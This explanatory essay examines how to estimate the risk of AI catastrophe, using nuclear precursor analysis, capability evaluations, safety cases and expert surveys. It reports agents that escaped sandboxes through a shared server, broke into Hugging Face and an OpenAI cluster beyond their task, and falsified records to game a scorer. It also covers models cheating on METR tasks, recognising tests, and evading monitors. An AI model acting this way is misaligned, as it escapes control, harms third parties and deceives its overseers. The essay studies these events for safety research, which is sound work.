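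Suppose a reactor overheats if it loses power from the grid and both of its backup generators fail. If it loses grid power once in ten years, and each generator fails one time in 100, the yearly risk is

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 100,000

This assumes that the generators fail independently. If a flood disables both in one of every 1,000 power cuts, the risk is about 11 times higher. In 2011, a single tsunami flooded most of the backup generators at Fukushima.

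The same mistake is easy to make outside engineering. titotal recalls that in 2015 Nate Silver, an American election forecaster, gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver assumed Trump had a 50 per cent chance of surviving each of six stages and multiplied the six probabilities together. But a candidate who survives the early stages is probably stronger than expected, and so more likely to survive the later ones.

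Engineers can also learn from accidents that nearly happen. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators at first misread the problem. The reactor was running at low power, and they stopped the leak in time. Eighteen months later a similar sequence of events melted part of the core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

The regulator set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979. For each event of this kind, analysts take the failures that occurred as given and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. An event counts as a precursor if that chance is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant one if it is at least 1 in 1,000. Suppose a group of reactors runs for a combined 1,000 years and has two precursors, with conditional probabilities of 1 in 100 and 1 in 500. The estimated accident rate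 is

(0.01 + 0.002) ÷ 1,000 = 12 in a million per reactor-year

The analysts can calculate this figure even though no accident has happened. They need a fairly complete map of the safeguards, a failure rate for each, reports of all the serious events, and the number of years of operation. AI developers could measure some of the failure rates, such as how often a monitor misses forbidden behaviour, but there is no agreed map of what would stop such a failure from becoming a catastrophe.

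### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Any of these methods could produce a tiny probability through a mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, separate the risk that an argument calculates from the risk that the argument is unsound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

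Suppose a safety report puts the chance of disaster at 1 in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious error, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it does, then the chance of both a serious error and a disaster is 1 in a million. That is a thousand times the reported risk, so the report's figure hardly affects the total.

Such errors occur even in careful work. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to release about 6 megatons of energy. It released 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the reaction.

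*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* quotes Bostrom's point that the chance of error in a risk assessment often matters more than the assessment itself. It adds that no model can supply the probability that the model itself is wrong, so anyone who follows Bostrom's advice must rely on a guess. Both points seem right. Allowing for model error can also lower an estimate. Someone who hears an argument for an 80 per cent chance of extinction, gives it a 50 per cent chance of being sound, and would otherwise put the risk at 1 per cent should settle on about 40 per cent. The adjustment pulls extreme figures towards whatever a person would have believed without the model, and for AI that belief is itself a judgement.

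### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents acted against real organisations without authorisation, in an incident serious enough to study as a precursor. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing how well several models could break into software, using weaker safeguards than its public products have. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and was not supposed to have internet access. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had not intended to release.

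The agents got around the isolation through a shared internal server that supplied them with software. They used it to reach the internet and leave messages for one another. Between 10 and 13 July they broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, using exposed login credentials and previously unknown security flaws. By 19 July they had also gained full administrative access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

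Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the attack for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Some wrote in their reasoning that the activity was outside the scope of their task, but continued.

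The agents were trying to pass their test. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents found out how to generate the required answers within hours, but assumed that an automated scorer would also check their method. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about this scorer. Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents were looking for solutions, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. On either account, the agents were cheating on a test. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check the method at all.

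The visible damage was small. Hugging Face reported that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected to the tests, and OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

The investigation by Wijk and colleagues is better evidence about the agents' behaviour than OpenAI's account alone, because the investigators took no payment and read transcripts that OpenAI had not edited. But they spent only six days at the company, concentrated on one week in July, and did not check OpenAI's report. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) adds that the records were incomplete and that the investigators used AI agents to help analyse them.

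### How much of the path the agents completed

A catastrophic loss of control would require several steps, and the July incident provides evidence about only some of them.

| Step | Observed in July 2026? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agents take harmful actions that no human directed | Yes | About 700 joined the attack |
| Agents meant to work alone combine their efforts | Yes | They divided up work on a shared message board |
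| They take control of computers outside their sandboxes | Yes | They did so at both Hugging Face and OpenAI |
| They falsify records of their actions | Partly | Small falsifications appeared in about 7 per cent of the transcripts studied |
| They keep operating after people try to stop them | Not tested | They ran on OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI began stopping the runs on 19 July |
| They gain the resources to do damage on a vast scale | Not tested | They were trying to pass a test |
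| Society cannot recover | Not tested | The damage was limited |

The first three steps matter because they were once easy to dismiss as speculation. Nobody can now reasonably claim that AI agents would never break into another organisation's computers unless a person told them to. The fourth step is weaker evidence, because the agents in the transcripts falsified records to deceive an automated scorer. They did not seem to be trying to hide from people, so we can't tell from this incident how well they would hide if they tried.

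An analyst of a nuclear precursor would next ask which safeguard prevented something worse. It is hard to credit any safeguard in this case. Wijk and colleagues attribute the attack's decline after 11 July to the end of many agents' runs and the lack of useful information about the scorer. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alert that exposed the activity only on 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also missed earlier chances to intervene. One OpenAI team had noticed agents using a message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant this was.

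Someone who thinks the catastrophic risk is low can reply that OpenAI had asked the agents to find ways into software, reduced their safeguards and given them impossible tasks, all of which a company could change. This is a good reason not to expect the same behaviour at the same rate from ordinary products. It is less reassuring about future tests, because developers will continue to test dangerous abilities on stronger models.

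A later incident offers some evidence of how well OpenAI's response worked. On 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, another agent allegedly escaped its sandbox during training and contacted an outside chatbot. IBTimes UK, citing a legal complaint against the company, reports that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the training run continued for another two hours. If the complaint is accurate, OpenAI detected the incident much faster than in July but still needed people to stop the system.

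### From incidents to a rate

To estimate an annual risk of catastrophe from the July attack, an analyst would need the probability that the remaining steps would have followed. One such incident in four years implies a risk of 0.25 per cent a year if that probability was 1 in 100, but 0.00025 per cent if it was 1 in 100,000. The investigations don't help to choose between these figures. Exame likewise notes that measuring such failures can help people to build protections but doesn't produce a rate for a future catastrophe. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, considers the existential risk "close to zero", but Exame describes this as his personal assessment, and it doesn't provide a rate either.

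The nuclear method also fits AI agents poorly. Unlike valves in a power station, the agents searched for the weakest point and told other agents when they found it, and hundreds joined the attack after others had posted a way in. Their failures were therefore far from independent, and a failure rate measured with one model may be much too low for a more capable one.

Even the number of incidents is uncertain. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company had admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint counts only 27 incidents that OpenAI had made public. IBTimes UK also cautions that the larger figure doesn't mean 80 successful attacks and that no court has tested the allegations. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the state's claim that OpenAI refused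 to give details of the "full universe of incidents known to the company". OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (NPR, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). Anthropic and Meta have also said that their systems broke into places they shouldn't have.

A company could report more incidents because it ran more tests, watched them more closely, or used a broader definition of losing control, so a larger count wouldn't necessarily mean that the company was more dangerous. Calculating a comparable rate would require the number of incidents, the number of test runs, and a definition that every developer applied in the same way.

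METR has proposed a partial remedy. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. This would bring AI incident reporting closer to the nuclear regulator's precursor programme, and repeated investigations could show which safeguards fail together. But a log can include only incidents that someone notices, so the agents most skilled at falsifying their records would be the least likely to appear in it.

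## What tests of dangerous capabilities establish

Incident reports cover only what has already gone wrong. Developers and governments also try to find out in advance what a model could do by running capability evaluations, which test it on tasks that could contribute to serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network. These tests provide a count of successes and failures at a defined task, which a few years without a catastrophe can't provide.

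### The steps from a test to a catastrophe

A model's ability to break into a simulated company network contributes to a catastrophe only if several more things go wrong. Someone has to use the model to attack real networks, or the model has to attack them without instructions. The safeguards have to fail, real networks have to be about as easy to break into as the simulated one, and the damage has to spread far beyond a single company.

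| What has to be true | Does testing measure it? |
|---|---|
| The model can do the task | Yes, this is what a capability evaluation measures |
| People can do harm with it, or it acts harmfully by itself | Partly. Trials compare people with and without the model, and simulations give the model chances to misbehave |
| Safeguards fail | Partly. Testers count how often they get past the safeguards, but attackers may find other ways |
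| Real conditions resemble the test | No, although testers can make a test more realistic |
| The damage reaches catastrophic scale | No |

A model's result on one measure of dangerous capability is a poor guide to its results on others. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological topics, measuring what each model knew, how well it resisted a persistent user who wanted forbidden help, and how usable its answers were when it gave in. Models with similar knowledge differed markedly in how well they resisted, and the ones that resisted best did not give less usable answers once they complied. The researchers add that a dangerous capability "does not measure realized harm", which also depends on what users intend and where a company deploys the model. The AI system that graded the answers gave scores 18 to 24 points higher, out of 100, than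 human experts did, so the researchers use its scores to rank models, not to measure absolute risk.

If *A* is the ability and *C* is a catastrophe that requires it, then

P(*C*) = P(*A*) × P(*C* | *A*)

where P(*C* | *A*) covers every other row of the table. Someone who gave a model a 50 per cent chance of having the ability, and then watched it succeed, should double her estimate of P(*C*), perhaps from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000. Proof that the model lacked the ability would cut her estimate to zero. Proving inability would therefore be worth much more than proving ability, but it is also much harder.

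### Why a failure proves less than a success

A model that does the task has shown that it can. A model that fails has shown only that this test did not find the ability. If it fails all of 10 attempts, the arithmetic is the same as for years without a catastrophe:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

If a model fails all 10 attempts in a test, its true success rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A much lower rate could be dangerous, because an attacker can keep trying. A model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time has a 60 per cent chance of failing all 10 test attempts. Over 20 attempts by an attacker, it has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

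This calculation also assumes that the tests showed the best the model could do. The testers may have given it poor tools, unclear instructions or too little time, and repeating the test doesn't correct for that. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, usually limits a model to 2.5 million tokens (the short chunks of text it reads and writes) per task in its main set of hacking exercises. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, within this limit, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest exercises on every attempt, but not the remaining one. When AISI removed the limit, the model solved that one on every attempt too.

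Suppose a test detects a dangerous ability 60 per cent of the time when a model has it. Someone who initially saw a 50 per cent chance that the model had the ability should still see a 29 per cent chance after the test fails to detect it. Testers rarely know the detection rate, because they learn that they missed an ability only when a later test or a real attacker reveals it.

Successes need checking as well, since a model may have seen the answers in training. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on known software flaws. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company suspected that the model had already seen some of the material. The company then built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public only between June and August. Astra still did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which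 is a much more convincing result than the perfect score.

### Simulated attacks on company networks

"The Last Ones" is AISI's simulation of an attack on a company network. It has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the simulation, in 3 of 10 runs. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

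The model completed the whole attack without help in 3 of 10 runs, which shows that it could do so but not how reliably, because that result is consistent with a true success rate of anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. A newer version of the same model completed the attack in 6 of 10 runs. That improvement could be luck, since two equally capable versions would differ by three or more runs about a quarter of the time.

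Better evidence of improvement comes from "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial equipment. The earlier version of Mythos Preview could not complete it. AISI warned that this did not necessarily show the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary computer network it had to get through first. The newer version completed the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. This doesn't show that the earlier version had the ability too, but the earlier failure could have reassured a government only briefly.

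No one defended the network in either simulation, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms. They also started with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to obtain. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems, and said it could not be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

AISI then built harder simulations. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes the results on the hardest so far, a network with stronger protections and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Twelve successes out of 12 imply a true success rate of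 at least 78 per cent under the same conditions. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. Experts can therefore badly misjudge how long models will keep failing a test.

The conditions were still easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI acknowledged that the network had automated protection but no security staff to respond, that AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and that a setup error let the models reach internal services they should have had to break into (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the results did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, and gave no evidence about whether it can evade a capable security team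 (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*).

In other ways the test may have been harder than reality. The same official noted that many real companies may be less secure than the simulated one. The models also had no internet access, which a real attacker would have. AISI had previously given agents internet access in some tests to mirror an attacker's tools. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute tightened its controls on that access after agents in one test acted against real people. Safer tests may therefore have to be less realistic, and a model's failure in a sealed environment is even weaker evidence than the arithmetic suggests.

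### A trial with 153 novices

A model's uplift is how much better people do with it than with the tools they would otherwise use. The model's own score on a capability test doesn't show this. Measuring uplift requires an estimate of how well people would do without the model, which a randomised trial can provide.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five laboratory tasks that together resemble the process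 of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a virus not known to cause disease. The assessors did not know which participants had used AI.

Access to language models did not raise the share of people who completed the three central tasks, which was the main outcome. Of the 77 people with access, 4 (5.2 per cent) completed all three, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6 per cent).

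However, the trial was too small to show that the models don't help. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without the models and 40 per cent with them, but the tasks turned out to be much harder than expected. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results favoured the AI group. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have reduced the chance of success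 by about a quarter, or more than doubled it. They put the probability that it helped at all at 85.5 per cent.

This is good evidence against a very large effect on ordinary novices. It is particularly useful because language models had already outscored experts on written biology tests, which could have led people to expect such an effect. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching.

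The trial is much weaker evidence about the worst case. An average over 77 novices can hide one unusually able person who benefits a great deal, and a catastrophe might require only one. Trained biologists might also get more from a model because they can spot its mistakes. The real process could be harder for the participants than the trial was, because they did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one project. The models are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

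Like a paired lending test, the trial supplies the missing comparison. A researcher can send a lender the same application twice under different names, but a person who has done a task once cannot repeat it as a beginner. Hong and colleagues therefore used random assignment to make the two groups alike on average, as Bertrand and Mullainathan had done earlier by randomly assigning names to résumés.

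The two kinds of test differ more in what they count, since a refused mortgage is itself a harm and a completed laboratory task is not. To convert an uplift of 1.42 into a number of deaths, an analyst would need to know how many people would attempt an attack, how often they would complete all the other steps, and how far the damage would spread. The trial measured none of these. Even a tenfold uplift would cause no deaths if nobody attempted an attack, and a small one could matter a lot if many people were already close to succeeding.

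### When a model cheats on its test

The clear comparison in the biology trial depended on judges who could tell whether a participant had finished a task. This can be hard with AI agents. METR summarises a model's ability at software work by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tried to estimate this for GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

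| How METR scored the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The middle interval runs from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work, which is too wide to be a useful measurement. It is this wide because METR had no data for several of the longest tasks after it excluded the cheating.

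A score that counts cheating as failure measures whether the model did the work as instructed, while one that counts it as success measures whether the model could pass by any means, which isn't evidence that it could do weeks of honest programming. But the ability to get round controls is itself dangerous. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were also trying to pass a test. A developer who discards every cheating attempt may therefore estimate programming skill better but overlook an ability that matters more for loss of control.

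METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, because other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI progress suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The conclusion is reasonable, but it is a judgement based on indirect evidence, and quoting only the 11.3 hours would make it look like a measurement.

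METR was also not fully independent. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the post, and the company could have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions, but advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Models that recognise a test

METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because if OpenAI could catch the model cheating and concealing its misconduct, it could probably catch worse tendencies too. METR would be more worried by a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. A model can therefore pass a test either because it always behaves well or because it behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested.

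The second explanation requires a model to recognise tests, and current models can often do so. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models records of conversations and computer tasks, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them which were which. Given one record of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like between 76 and 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Among the models from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest did best. The researchers measured only whether models could tell the difference when asked, not how often models consider the question unprompted or act on the answer.

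If a model can recognise tests, a clean test record could be much weaker evidence that it is safe. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of the tasks it takes to be real, and a developer tests it 50 times. If it never recognises a test, it has an 8 per cent chance of getting through all 50 without misbehaving. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests and behaves perfectly in those, it misbehaves in only 1 per cent of runs, and its chance of a clean record rises to 61 per cent. A model that never misbehaves always has a clean record, so it is 13 times as likely as the misbehaving model to produce one in the first case, but less than twice as likely in the second.

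More testing would help as long as the model sometimes mistakes a test for real use. After 500 clean runs, the odds in the second case rise to about 150 to 1. But if the model recognised every test, no number of clean runs would distinguish it from a safe one.

A model that realises it is in a simulation may also do something harmful because it expects no consequences, which can make the results look worse than they should. In a test of ability, a model could deliberately do badly, but it can't succeed at something beyond its ability unless it finds a way to cheat. This is another reason to trust a failure less than a success.

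Some evidence suggests that recognising a test does change a model's behaviour. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite experiments in which safety-relevant behaviour shifted after researchers altered the internal signals associated with this recognition. The effect may depend on the purpose a model infers for the test. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that different forms of awareness affect behaviour differently, so developers can't make a test valid just by reducing how often a model mentions being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from experiments on 37 openly available models.

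After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built tests in which its models could attack nearby security systems instead of solving a difficult task. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI attributes Astra's result to better training, which may well be the main reason. But the tests imitated an incident that had been in the news, and a model that recognised them would also have made no attacks.

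### Deciding that a capability "cannot be ruled out"

Developers have to act on results like these before anyone can resolve the doubts. Several have set capability thresholds in advance and committed to stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. When a model reaches High, the company must sufficiently reduce the risks before releasing it. When a model reaches Critical, the company must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release.

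A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Both conditions concern the model's ability, and neither requires an estimate of how many people an attack would hurt.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then still in development, was at the Critical level. It based this on internal tests from the previous few days and on expert opinion (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI was deciding what to assume while it gathered more evidence. It did not find that Astra had reached the Critical level or give a probability that it had. The company can treat a model as below the threshold as long as tests show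 that it falls clearly short, but once they no longer show this, it treats the model as if it might be above.

This reverses the usual burden of proof in lending, where an investigator has to show a gap before accusing a lender. It also led OpenAI to pause internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, and to start monitoring everything the model did as an agent. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) still described the evidence as preliminary on 18 August.

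On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. The strongest evidence came from expert-led assessments, in which the model discovered unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. Because this was real software, these successes are better evidence of what the model can do in real conditions than results from a simulated network. The precaution was shown to be justified within four weeks, but one case can't show how often such precautions are justified. OpenAI has not always waited to be certain whether a model meets a threshold. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that the company is "treating" that family of models as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk.

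Whether a company can rule out a capability depends partly on how hard it looks. A weak test that few models pass would make it easy to rule out a capability, and a company under commercial pressure has a reason not to improve the test. Words such as "many" and "well-protected" also leave room for argument. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, company leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process. Independent tests are therefore valuable. AISI's December results support OpenAI's decision, because both Astra models broke into a well-protected network when given only an objective. That support is weaker because the network was simulated and the setup error gave the models a head start.

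### What a safety case adds

As long as a model fails tests of dangerous abilities, its developer can argue that it is too weak to do much harm. Once the model passes, the developer needs a different argument, usually that the safeguards will hold. Such an argument can take the form of a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. Industries where failures can kill people have long used safety cases.

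A safety case for releasing Astra might rest on three claims: that outsiders can't use the model for serious attacks, that it won't start such attacks itself, and that monitoring will stop it if it does. OpenAI has published evidence on all three. In tests where people tried to get round its rules on hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

That figure would not be enough to support the claim about outsiders. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who made 10 attempts would have a 59 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. OpenAI therefore adds separate software to screen for misuse and restricts the most advanced features to a small group of users. A safety case would have to show that these protections don't all fail together, just as an engineer would have to show that one flood could not disable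 both of a reactor's backup generators.

The other two claims are harder to support because they share a weakness. The evidence that Astra won't attack anyone on its own comes largely from tests that it might recognise. Monitoring is meant to catch what those tests miss, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when researchers told it to. OpenAI notes that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests with such instructions, and that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security restrictions. Still, a model that could both recognise tests and evade monitors would undermine both claims.

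Listing the claims makes a weakness like this easier to find than in a table of test scores. It doesn't provide the missing evidence, and a neat argument can persuade people more than it should. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's warning about risk calculations also applies here, because the chance that the argument is wrong may be larger than the risk it says remains. Someone also has to decide how safe is "acceptably" safe. OpenAI decided that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release, and it published no probability that they would fail.

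## What expert probability estimates establish

OpenAI gave no probability that Astra's safeguards would fail, but many people have estimated the probability of AI catastrophe as a whole. In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton said of the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", but he thought 10 per cent was "not an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. His better-known range of 10 to 20 per cent covered three decades. A steady risk of 10 per cent a decade comes to 27 per cent over three decades, above that range, so either Hinton has become more worried or he never meant the figures to be compared in this way.

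### Asking, pooling and paying

A survey is the easiest way to get a probability estimate from experts. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. A forecasting tournament takes months. The organisers ask the same people many questions, let them read and criticise one another's reasons, and offer prizes.

Summarising expert estimates in one figure requires choosing how to combine them. Suppose five researchers answer 0.1, 1, 5, 20 and 55 per cent. The median, or middle answer, is 5 per cent. The mean is 16.2 per cent, because the highest answer pulls it up. The geometric mean, which treats the step from 0.1 to 1 per cent as equal to the step from 1 to 10, is 3.5 per cent. A newspaper could accurately report any of these figures.

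Pooling helps when people make different mistakes. If each forecaster's error has a part that everyone shares, with variance *s*², and a private part, with variance *u*², then the average of *n* forecasts has an error variance of

*s*² + *u*² ÷ *n*

Averaging more forecasts reduces the errors particular to each forecaster but not the errors they share. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that forecasters of AI catastrophe may mostly share the same biases. Language models may be an extreme case, because they learn from much the same text, including news about earlier surveys. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered one of AI Impacts' questions, but agreement among them could come from a single earlier estimate.

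It is hard to pay forecasters for accuracy when a question concerns the year 2100, and impossible if the event would kill everyone. Reciprocal scoring avoids the delay by rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. In trials on questions such as the effects of COVID-19 policies, it produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that its defenders assume that forecasters who work harder get closer to the truth, and that forecasters have no easier way to predict what others will say. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI extinction, because there may be little evidence to find, and anyone entering a new tournament can look up the medians from the last one and start from those.

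Experts' predictions of how other experts will answer are also easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, asked its panel of AI experts what percentage of the panel would choose each of slow, moderate and rapid progress as the best description of events in December 2030. A reader commenting on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* questioned whether the results were probabilities. Someone certain that 20 per cent of the panel would choose "rapid" would answer 20, even if she thought rapid progress had almost no chance of being the panel's main choice. The institute agreed to correct a related error in its description of the results.

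### The tournament of 2022

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either specialists in dangers such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war, or superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions over a year or two.

The AI experts gave a median probability of 3 per cent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25 to 12 per cent. The superforecasters' median was 0.38 per cent, and three-quarters of them gave 1 per cent or less. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the estimates of an expert near the top of the first range and a superforecaster near the bottom of the second would differ by a factor of at least 100.

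According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the tournament was meant to combine experts' knowledge with superforecasters' skill to produce a consensus. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's views, despite incentives to share their best arguments. If the evidence had been decisive, capable people who read the same arguments should have moved closer together. Some participants blamed the format instead. One recalled usually waiting more than a week for feedback, and another doubted that comment threads were suited to such complicated questions.

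The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that participants who gave high risk estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear weapons, so differing views of how fragile the world is may account for some of the disagreement about AI. Participants who were best at predicting other people's views gave lower estimates for every kind of catastrophe, which supports the lower figures if reciprocal scoring identifies accurate forecasters. But people whose own views are typical of a group may find it easier to guess what the group thinks.

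### The newer surveys

AI Impacts surveys far more people and asks less of each. Its 2023 survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), covered 2,778 researchers. One question was how likely progress in AI was to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered it gave a median estimate of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, the same figures as in the example of five invented researchers above.

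In December 2024, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 researchers who had published at six leading venues for the next round of its survey. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The median answer to the extinction question doubled to 10 per cent, and the mean rose to 18.3 per cent.

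| Who answered | When | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date given | 5% |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date given | 10% |

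The doubling of the median overstates how much the estimates rose. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 per cent. If two in every hundred had answered slightly lower, the median would have fallen below 10 per cent, perhaps to 5, because respondents tend to give round numbers. The mean, which is less sensitive to such small shifts, rose by only 2 percentage points.

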